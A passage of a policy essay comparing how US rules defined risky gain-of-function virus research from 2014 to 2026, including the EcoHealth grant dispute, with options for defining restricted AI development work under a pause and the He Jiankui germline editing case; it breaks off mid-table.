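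The reviewers saw only projects referred by the agency that wanted to fund them. They weighed each project's risks and benefits, looked for safer alternatives, and judged whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The agency did not have to follow their recommendation.

By September 2022 HHS had reviewed three projects, all on influenza and all referred by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research of this kind. Two dated from 2013 and had been subject to the pause. HHS approved them in 2018, and they finished the next year. The reviewers found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but the researchers redesigned it so that it no longer involved an enhanced pathogen, and NIH funded that version.

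There are several possible explanations for why only three reviews took place in nearly five years. Few projects may have met the definition. Scientists may have avoided proposing work that would need a review, or withdrawn it, though the Congressional Research Service found no public data on this. Or officials may have failed to refer projects that did meet the definition. GAO did not establish that this had happened, but it found that HHS could not rule it out, because HHS had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told GAO that some readers might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain".

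NIH officials insisted that the criteria were clear, but NIAID had written its own guidance to help staff apply them, which advised referring a project when in doubt. HHS also withheld the reviewers' names and qualifications from the public, partly because people had threatened staff they associated with gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but GAO thought HHS could still publish the reviewers' fields of expertise and explain how they applied the criteria. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS had not carried out these recommendations by December 2025.

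### The EcoHealth grant

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, had an NIH grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people, and it passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH had to decide whether the pause covered some of this work. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group, later obtained the agency's emails by suing it, and described them along with the official letters in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

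In May 2016 EcoHealth reported that its partners in Wuhan had already made two hybrids of different bat coronaviruses related to SARS. It proposed to test how well the hybrids could infect mice that carried some human genes, and to make similar hybrids based on MERS. NIH staff asked whether the pause applied.

Peter Daszak, who led EcoHealth, replied in a letter of 8 June that it did not. He argued that the existing hybrids were "SARS-like" rather than SARS, and that an earlier study suggested they should not be more harmful to animals. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the MERS-like hybrids would cause disease. He promised that if any hybrid turned out to be more harmful, the researchers would stop all the experiments and tell NIH.

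An NIH official sent the proposal to more than a dozen colleagues. One, a branch chief at NIAID, agreed that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS work, but thought Daszak's promise was an adequate safeguard. Several others replied in a line or so that they had no concerns.

On 7 July NIH told EcoHealth that the pause did not apply, but set a condition based on Daszak's promise. If a hybrid grew more than ten times as much as the original virus, the researchers had to stop at once and notify NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. Daszak wrote back that he was happy to hear "our Gain of Function spending pause has been lifted", although NIH held that the pause had never covered the work.

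One of the hybrids later grew much better in the mice than the original virus, at times exceeding the permitted margin. In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, wrote to Congress that the infected mice had also become sicker. He called this result unexpected and said EcoHealth had failed to report it immediately, as the grant required. EcoHealth answered that it had described the experiment in a 2018 progress report and that the results did not meet NIH's condition for stopping. HHS rejected this defence, suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024, and in January 2025 barred both EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years.

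The dispute over the grant is separate from the question of where COVID-19 came from. The viruses in these experiments were too genetically different from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have given rise to it. Nobody has proved that SARS-CoV-2 escaped from a laboratory or that it spread naturally from animals.

### How officials and critics read the definition

Officials and their critics disagreed over which viruses the pause covered. Richard Ebright, a professor at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, calls the branch chief's conclusion a "deliberate misrepresentation" because the pause applied to "SARS viruses". The text of the pause is unclear about whether these include close relatives found in bats. The plural suggests more than one virus, but the government's explanation of the pause had a footnote extending it to every influenza virus,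 "not only highly pathogenic strains", and no such note for SARS. The broader reading is more natural given the purpose of the pause, because a SARS-like virus that became able to spread among people would be dangerous whatever its name. The narrower reading is still possible, and the emails do not prove that the officials adopted it in bad faith.

They also disagreed about how much the later results count against the decision. The rule was about what scientists reasonably anticipate, so a surprising result does not by itself prove a violation. But NIH had relied heavily on the applicant to make the forecast. Daszak's letter cited one study that found a similar hybrid less infectious than SARS. It also cited a more recent study of the parent virus and its close relatives, but did not mention that study's conclusion that these viruses could infect people directly. The condition NIH imposed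 shows that officials considered stronger growth possible, but the rule did not define how likely a result had to be to count as "reasonably anticipated", so neither side could show that the other was wrong.

The term caused further confusion in Congress. In 2021 Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, told senators that NIH had not funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, by which he meant research that met the government's definition. In May 2024 Tabak answered a similar question from a House subcommittee with "If you're speaking about the generic term, yes, we did", and explained that most such work is harmless and unregulated. The two answers are consistent, but someone who heard only Fauci's could easily have concluded that nobody in Wuhan had altered a virus with NIH's money. Fauci appeared before a Senate committee again on 29 July 2026, at a hearing covered in *Fauci Hearing Brings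 Renewed Scrutiny to Risky Gain-of-Function Research* (Zdan, 2026).

If HHS's account is right, the case involved both erosion and circumvention. In 2016, NIH decided that the pause did not cover work close to what it was meant to stop, and this decision broke no rule. EcoHealth then broke the condition that was supposed to make the decision safe by failing to report the result. The condition was sensible in one respect, because it depended on what happened in the experiment rather than on a forecast. But NIH could learn the result only from EcoHealth, which relied on its partners in Wuhan.

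### From the 2024 policy to the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House published a policy to replace P3CO and an older set of rules on research that others could misuse. The policy divided this research into two categories. Category 1 covered work on listed pathogens and toxins that might yield something harmful. Category 2 covered creating or using pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and required a review by the department funding the work.

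The policy finally defined "reasonably anticipated". Experts in the field had to expect the result with a "non-trivial likelihood". That likelihood did not have to be high, but highly unlikely results did not count. In the example of the ten laboratories, each with a 20% chance of a dangerous result, all ten experiments would probably have qualified for review.

This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH's notice to researchers defined this as research on an infectious agent or toxin that involves "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The definition was not limited to particular viruses or to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. NIH would end its support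 for such projects in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend its support for the rest.

NIH suspended about 40 projects in 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2014. As in 2014, the suspension lasted much longer than planned. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025, but the White House did not approve it until 20 July 2026.

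### The 2026 prohibition

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research outright. The ban covers research on any biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

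The seven outcomes are:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
3. making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a population more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that has died out or been eradicated.

The policy has a separate category for projects that "could potentially" have one of these outcomes, with similar consequences. The government may fund them only after an independent body has confirmed that they do not meet the definition of dangerous research. For this category, the policy reuses the 2024 standard of a "non-trivial likelihood". A substantial risk therefore leads to a ban and a non-trivial one to a review, but the policy does not define the line between them.

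Under the 2014 pause, an agency head could exempt research that met the definition. The 2026 policy has no such exemption from its ban. Officials can ask for a faster review in an emergency or for national security, but reviewers must still decide whether the work is dangerous. However, under a footnote to the definition, reviewers must weigh any contribution to treatments and vaccines against the possible harm, so a project's benefits can affect whether it counts as dangerous. The definition can therefore do part of what an exemption did, but outsiders will find it harder to count how often officials use it this way.

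The policy also makes it riskier to misclassify a project. In 2014 the government announced no specific penalty for researchers who wrongly decided that the pause did not apply to them. Now researchers must state in writing whether their work meets the definition, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and a researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Researchers who were once tempted to read the definition narrowly now have a strong reason to report, redesign or abandon any project that might be covered.

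Agencies had 90 days to create the review body and 120 to issue guidance. The second deadline fell in mid-November 2026, although another passage of the policy allows them 180 days, until January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, kept the projects NIH had flagged in 2025 on hold until the guidance and the review body were in place. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed them as paused, more than a year after the suspension began.

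### The objection from scientists

Many microbiologists think these definitions stop research that has little to do with pandemics. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the dispute, notes that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more people than any other infection, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Researchers routinely study how the bacteria become drug-resistant in order to develop better drugs, and this work may fit a definition that mentions resistance to treatment. NIH also stopped some antibody research, including work with no direct link to a pathogen.

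The American Society for Microbiology objected that the 2026 policy describes its categories so broadly that it would impede the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research "to detect, prevent, and treat illness" (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

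The government responds that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. This assurance is weaker than the exclusions in P3CO, which named surveillance and the production of vaccine strains, so researchers knew in advance that such work was exempt from review. Under the 2026 policy, a vaccine researcher who studies how a virus might escape immunity has to argue that the project carries no substantial risk, could not have serious consequences, or is worth the danger.

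It is uncertain how much a broad ban would hold back vaccine development. GAO's 2026 report found that research on enhancing pathogens had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but it found no broad agreement on how far such research had led directly to vaccines or treatments. That weakens the case for the riskiest experiments. It doesn't weaken the complaint about suspending tuberculosis and antibody projects, since a researcher can think all pandemic flu experiments should stop and still see no reason to suspend those projects.

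Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long wanted stricter rules for dangerous pathogen research, thinks the policy could prove too strict or too lax. Both are possible because the policy relies heavily on undefined words such as "substantial" and "significant". A cautious review body could block most work on drug resistance, while a permissive one could decide that hardly any experiment has consequences serious enough to fall under the policy.

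### Which changes narrowed the rule and which widened it

| Rule | Pathogens covered | Likelihood required | What happens to covered work | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | "Reasonably anticipated", undefined | No new federal money without an exemption | 21 projects affected, ten exempted |
| 2017 framework (P3CO) | Any that could cause a severe pandemic | "Reasonably anticipated", undefined | Review by HHS | Three reviews by September 2022 |
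| 2024 policy | Listed agents, and any with enhanced pandemic potential | Non-trivial | Review by the institution or department | Overtaken by the 2025 order |
| 2025 order, as NIH applied it | Any infectious agent or toxin | Not specified | Suspension, or termination in some countries | About 40 projects suspended |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Substantial for the ban, non-trivial for review | Ban or independent review | Too early to tell |

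The rule narrowed most clearly in 2017. HHS extended it to all kinds of pathogens, but only if they were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and excluded vaccine and surveillance work. At most two of the 21 projects from the pause went on to an HHS review. The consequence for these projects was also milder, because reviewers assessed and approved them, whereas the pause had withheld their funding. NIH had also narrowed the pause in 2016, through its decision on EcoHealth, without changing the pause's wording.

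The 2024 policy would have widened the rule moderately by setting a low threshold for "reasonably anticipated", but officials had little chance to apply it before the 2025 order called for its replacement. That order widened the rule far more by dropping the requirement that a pathogen be able to cause a pandemic. NIH then suspended about 40 projects, but so many were on tuberculosis that the number is a poor measure of how much pandemic risk the order removed. The 2026 policy keeps the wide range of pathogens and turns the suspension into a ban, but its test of serious consequences could let reviewers release some of the suspended work.

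The restrictions have never applied to privately funded research. The NSABB recommended in 2016 that the government find ways to oversee dangerous research regardless of who funded it. Ten years later, universities that receive federal life-science money must report such research even when someone else funds it, but the ban still applies only to federal money. The government acknowledges in the 2026 policy that it would need a new law to stop research it doesn't fund.

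## Where to draw the boundary of restricted AI work

Since 2014 the US government has defined dangerous virus research in five different ways. Anyone drafting an AI pause also has to define the restricted work, in a field that changes faster. They can define it by the size of a training run, the capability of the resulting model, the type of work, or its stated purpose.

| Boundary | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who can judge |
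|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training run | Large runs, whatever their purpose | Better methods; gains made without training | Inspectors who can count chips and hours |
| Measured capability | Any model past a set score, however the company built it | Abilities the score does not reflect | Testers with access to the model and its training data |
| Type of activity | Experiments, data work and training that improve models | Cheap ideas; mislabelled work | Auditors with the company's computing logs |
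| Stated purpose | Work whose sponsors admit what it is for | The same work under another description | At first, only the people doing it |

### The size of a training run

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies mainly on size, measured in FLOP. An inspector can estimate a run's size without understanding the model:

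FLOP = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

The treaty requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and forbids those above 10²⁴ FLOP. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must sit in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The largest cluster allowed outside such a facility, 16 H100s working at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, would take 7.3 days to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

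A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them openly. Nobody can recall the openly released models, but a treaty can limit how much people improve them.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. To leave a margin for error, they set the prohibition threshold slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The treaty would therefore forbid some training runs that are probably harmless.

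A size limit also leaves out gains that need no training. The treaty defines a training run as a process that changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Better prompts, better tools and more time to work on each problem can improve a model's results without changing its parameters.

### How a fixed limit loosens

The larger gap comes from better training methods. Scher and colleagues assume, on the basis of a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Suppose some dangerous capability needs a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today. After *t* years it needs 10²⁵ / 3ᵗ, which drops to the legal limit of 10²⁴ when 3ᵗ = 10. So

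*t* = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

After that, a company could build the model legally although nobody had changed the limit or broken it.

The chip limit loosens at the same rate. Work that takes 16 H100s today would take about five a year from now and one in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. The limits have already loosened somewhat since they wrote the draft. If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 achieves what took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, and that is more compute than DeepSeek-V3 needed.

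Recent evidence suggests that threefold may now be too low. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

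Loss falls when methods improve, but also when a company trains larger models on more chips. A graph of loss against release dates does not separate the two causes, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that efficiency improves seven times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. But if better methods explain even part of the acceleration, the estimate of 2.1 years is too long. If efficiency improved ninefold each year, the capability in the example would become legal to build in about a year, and if it improved 27-fold, in about eight months.

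### Why the draft treaty restricts research too

Lowering the limit every year would keep up with steady progress, but progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to Ho and colleagues. A second discovery of that size would bring the 10²⁵ FLOP in the example down to 1.4 × 10²⁴, less than four months of ordinary progress from the limit. Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches to AI that need far less computation than current ones. They conclude that a limit on training would fail without a limit on research, and would restrict four kinds:

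1. training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to develop
2. ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or to evade the FLOP limits
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The list of restricted topics includes chips because a data centre with more efficient chips draws less power and is easier to hide. Officials would classify each topic as either controlled, which means governments monitor it, or prohibited. No country could fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

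Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Restricting it also removes much of the clarity that made FLOP attractive as a measure for the treaty, because an inspector can count operations, but someone has to decide what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean.

### Measured capability

Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), the loss is

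*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when loss on OpenAI's test text reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know which abilities they will be.

A limit on loss applies whether a company improved its model with more chips or better methods, so it would not loosen as a FLOP limit does. It also partly answers the complaint that nobody can judge a model before training it, because loss falls gradually during training and a company can watch it and stop. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's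 loss curve in reply to Pachocki.

Both of them acknowledge the weakness that loss measures only pretraining. It does not reflect the reinforcement learning that companies then use to teach a model to write code and solve scientific problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved until late 2025, including its first models that reason step by step. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds it plausible that companies could now build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models.

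Loss is also hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) observes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one in four. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss is ln 4, or 1.39. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in two, so its loss per token is ln 2, or 0.69, even though its prediction is equally good. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a text fairly easily.

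They worry more about cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the training code and data, or training the model a little further to see what it can do. Honest changes could be just as hard to judge, such as a company switching from next-token prediction to some other training task. Pachocki does not specify who would decide.

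Companies could also keep discovering better methods without using them. If the limit then ended, or a rival stole the methods, capabilities would jump. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, but would like it much more if companies also had to restrict research on pretraining methods. They arrive at the same combination as Scher and colleagues, but start from a different measure.

### Type of activity

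A cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research needs a definition of that research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for the definition. First, cutting the compute spent on the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially. Second, this must remain true even if companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid the label. Third, the definition must be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases, even when they disagree about how useful the work is.

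Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three requirements. But capabilities work would then always take up 100% of the company's compute, so a cap on its share would be meaningless and a government would have to limit total compute instead. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies spend the rest of their compute on safety and keep serving outsiders. Serving outsiders spreads both the power of the models and knowledge of what they can do.

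They therefore exclude some work from the capabilities category, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If officials found these exclusions too hard to apply, they could drop one or both, which would bring the definition closer to the simple version.

Westover and Sheffield do not claim to identify exactly which work improves models. They would much rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress. Under a cap, the first mistake uses up some of a company's allowance, while the second lets the company do restricted work without limit. They also think it doesn't matter how the definition treats activities that use very little compute. That is reasonable for a rule about compute, but it leaves out ideas that need little compute and have large effects, such as the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT.

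### Three hard cases

A company might build 500 programming tasks, each with an automatic grader, to test whether its model can do AI research. The same tasks and graders could be used to train the model by reinforcement learning, even though building them looks like safety work. Even if nobody trains on them, researchers could use the scores to choose between training methods. Companies could easily avoid restrictions by labelling capabilities work "evaluation", so to prevent this, the definition should count work like this as capabilities work by default. The company could qualify for an exclusion by keeping the tasks away from its training teams, or by having an outside evaluator build them and run them on finished models.

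Researchers studying how a model represents deception might discover that part of the network does nothing, and that removing it makes training 10% cheaper. Such interpretability research would ordinarily count as a narrow safety activity. Dean and Larsen's definition of restricted work covers compute with "any positive capabilities effects", so the finding would move the project into the restricted category. But they also define non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects of this sort, which would leave room for a small gain. The looser wording is more workable, since almost any insight into a model might help someone improve it. Auditors could exempt the original study from the cap but count every later experiment that develops the cheaper training method. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have governments set up a secure channel for reporting restricted discoveries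 made by accident, though a 10% saving might not be dramatic enough to qualify.

If a company sells a coding assistant, stores its customers' sessions and trains its next model on them, Dean and Larsen would count the compute behind those sessions as capabilities compute, even if the company paraphrased the sessions first. In their illustration of a company without pacing, this applies to about a tenth of customer traffic. One difficulty is that if a company reported sessions as customer service in January and decided in June to train on them, it would have to correct the January figures. Compute is also a poor measure of what the data are worth, because a few thousand sessions in which an expert corrected the model could matter more than millions of routine ones.

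In all three cases the classification depends on how the results are used. An auditor who sees only project descriptions would misclassify many projects. Even good logs would have to link each job to the later training runs that used its output.

### "Reasonably anticipated" in an AI rule

An AI rule that borrowed this undefined phrase from the 2014 US pause would have the same weakness on a larger scale. Suppose a company plans to test 200 changes to its training method, each with an independent 3% chance of making its models significantly more capable. If the phrase means "more likely than not", the rule covers none of the experiments, even though the company can expect about six successes and has a 99.8% chance of at least one.

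AI agents can run a series like this in days, so the rule should apply to the whole research programme and state how likely a gain has to be for the work to be restricted. The draft treaty has a similar gap, since it restricts research that "would materially advance" towards superintelligence but doesn't state how likely that advance has to be.

The phrase would work better for loss than for abilities. Researchers can forecast loss fairly well, so a company that planned a run expected to pass a loss limit could hardly claim to be surprised. They are much worse at forecasting which abilities a model will have at a given loss, as Pachocki's uncertainty about the range from 0.68 to 0.7 illustrates.

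A rule could also include a condition based on results, like the one NIH set for EcoHealth. For example, researchers might have to stop and report if a new method reached the same loss with 10% less computation. An AI company's computers record results automatically, so an auditor with access to the records would not have to wait for the company to report them, as NIH did with EcoHealth.

### Stated purpose

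A boundary based on purpose is hard to apply, because researchers know their own purpose best and have a reason to misstate it. It also doesn't cover dangerous results that nobody intended. For example, an international protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so it allows a laser designed for another use even if it happens to blind people. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol as a precedent for banning a technology in advance, but consider its wording too weak for superintelligence, which a company might create without meaning to.

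Their draft treaty presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say, so inspectors have to prove only the size of the run. The treaty permits applied research in fields such as medicine, but an applied purpose is not enough. The research must also not improve general abilities, so a company could not train a stronger general-purpose model and justify it as drug discovery.

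### The objection that nobody can draw the line

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a Brookings response to the 2023 open letter, asked what size of system a moratorium would cover, which metric would define size, who would measure it, and whether anyone could write a size limit without loopholes. It also asked whether the moratorium would cover related technologies that let people build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training.

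The open letter referred only to systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and did not specify a size, a metric or a method of measurement. Scher and colleagues have since proposed specific numerical limits, with inspectors to check them. Treaties have used such limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which spared them arguments over what counted as a "large" test.

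The question about related technologies is harder, because the threefold yearly improvement is the loophole Brookings had in mind. Closing it means restricting research, and no number defines the restricted topics. The best reply is that a boundary can work without being exact, as long as developers lose more than they gain by getting around it. Westover and Sheffield apply this principle when they accept many false positives. If a government still could not manage the distinctions, it could limit a company's total compute instead.

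This reply means accepting that the rule will stop some harmless work. In the United States, a broad definition has hindered tuberculosis researchers whom it caught by mistake. Whether such harm is justified depends on how dangerous the restricted work is, which is a separate question from where to draw the line. Leicht considers many of the mechanisms for pacing AI flawed but argues for working them out now, because policymakers who feel pressed to act will otherwise adopt a bad one.

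### Who may revise the definition

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body may immediately change the FLOP limits, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, approves it.

The veto protects both countries from an overzealous official, but the FLOP limits become looser over time unless they are lowered. To keep its original effect, the limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. A country that wanted a weaker treaty could get one by vetoing each reduction. The drafters could prevent this by writing a yearly reduction into the treaty and requiring both countries to agree before cancelling it.

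The boundary of restricted research can also move without a formal change. An office within the technical body would "interpret and clarify" the categories when researchers, companies or governments ask. Any workable rule needs someone to interpret it, but NIH also narrowed its pause by interpretation, in its 2016 decision on EcoHealth. The public learned the officials' reasoning only through a lawsuit.

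The main difference between openly updating the rule and quietly narrowing it is whether outsiders can see the change and measure its effect. Suppose a company reclassifies its evaluation work and its reported capabilities share drops from 25% to 20%. If an auditor publishes the share under both the old and new definitions, everyone can see that the work itself has not changed. The office that interprets the rule should publish each ruling with its reasons and an estimate of how much compute it reclassifies. Rulings that loosen the rule should take effect only after a delay, so that others have time to object.

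Each company currently writes its own definition. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute and describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. These evaluators could check whether Anthropic applies its categories consistently. But unless they can also object publicly when the categories change, Anthropic could lower the share of compute it reports for a category by redefining it.

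## Germline editing: published criteria taken as permission

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. China's health ministry had prohibited this, and scientific bodies around the world had called it premature. But the US National Academies had published criteria for allowing heritable genome editing one day, and He Jiankui cited them as approval. Only his own team judged whether the project met them.

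### The rules before 2018

CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, made heritable genome editing a practical possibility. In December 2015 the US academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit on it in Washington. The closing statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), encouraged laboratory research on embryos but opposed using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The organising committee called any clinical use, including trials, irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. It said no proposed use yet met these conditions.

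The committee did not explain how to recognise a consensus or who would declare one. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has the same gap. Because the committee accepted that each country regulates work on its own territory, its statement had no legal force.

China's rules were stricter on paper. In 2003 the health ministry issued standards for fertility clinics that prohibited genetic manipulation of human eggs, sperm and embryos for reproduction. Guidelines on stem cell research from the same year barred scientists from implanting embryos they had used in experiments. Neither set conditions that a researcher could claim to have met. But these were ministry rules rather than legislation, and they carried no criminal penalties. The ministry could discipline a licensed clinic but had much less power over a university biophysicist.

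Since December 2015, the US Congress has used a budget rider to bar the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from spending money to review research that intentionally makes a heritable genetic change to a human embryo. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that this effectively makes it illegal to implant an edited embryo, because a clinical trial cannot begin without the agency's review. Privately funded laboratory work remains legal. The rider lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done every year.

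### What the academies changed in 2017

In a February 2017 report on human genome editing, a committee of the US academies concluded that heritable editing was not ready for trials in people, but that "caution does not mean prohibition". According to the National Academies' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017), the committee intended its criteria for countries that already permitted such editing, and for the United States if Congress dropped the rider.

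Critics thought the committee had abandoned earlier positions. *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* (Lowthorp and Darnovsky, 2017) pointed out that starting no longer depended on the broad societal consensus required in 2015. The public would instead have a continuing say in how countries used the technology. The committee also moved the main ethical boundary. A European convention signed by thirty-five countries forbids heritable changes whatever their purpose, but the committee would have allowed changes that prevent serious disease and excluded enhancement. It conceded that the line between prevention and enhancement is blurry.

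Some of the criteria were also vague. The first required an "absence of reasonable alternatives", which the committee did not define. For most couples who carry a genetic disease, the obvious alternative is to test embryos and implant a healthy one. When Lowthorp asked at the report's launch whether a moral objection to embryo testing would satisfy the criterion, Robin Lovell-Badge, a member of the committee, said it would.

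People on both sides shortened what the committee wrote. Lowthorp and Darnovsky quote it as concluding that trials "should be permitted", but the summary of the National Academy of Sciences' *Human Genome Editing* continues "only if done within a regulatory framework" that includes the criteria. Without those words, a list of obstacles reads like a decision to go ahead. The German Ethics Council thought opinion had shifted more generally, from forbidding heritable editing while the risks were unknown to permitting it once they were known.

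### He Jiankui's project

Chinese investigators later found that He Jiankui began assembling a team in June 2016, eight months before the academies' report. In March 2017 he wrote an ethics case for a hospital's reviewers. MIT Technology Review reported that he told them the academies had "for the first time" approved the editing of human embryos to treat serious disease. The academies are advisory bodies with no power to approve experiments.

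A form from the same month appeared to show that the ethics committee of a private hospital in Shenzhen had approved the project. The hospital later said its committee had never met to discuss the project, and that it suspected someone had forged the signatures.

He Jiankui used an HIV support group to recruit couples in which only the man had the virus. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine development. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had other men take the blood tests in the fathers' place. Eight couples enrolled and one withdrew.

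During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the team used CRISPR to disable a gene called CCR5, which makes a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter a cell. Some people of European descent inherit a mutation that disables both copies of the gene, which makes them highly resistant to infection. The twins were born in autumn 2018. One twin had changes in both copies of the gene, but the other had changes in only one copy, which would not have prevented infection. A third edited child was born to another couple in 2019.

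He Jiankui did not enter the trial in a public registry until 8 November 2018. MIT Technology Review found the entry and published a story on 25 November. The Associated Press followed within hours, and He Jiankui posted videos announcing the births. On 28 November he presented the work at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned the work, citing an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed protocol, a failure to protect participants, and secrecy.

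In January 2019 provincial investigators reported that He Jiankui had forged ethics documents and deliberately avoided supervision. His university dismissed him. On 30 December a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). No Chinese criminal law yet covered implanting edited embryos, so prosecutors relied on a law meant for unlicensed doctors.

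### Did the project meet the criteria?

The committee wrote its criteria for countries that allowed heritable editing, so they did not apply to a trial in China. The project would also have failed most of the criteria.

| Criterion in the 2017 report | He Jiankui's project | Met? |
|---|---|---|
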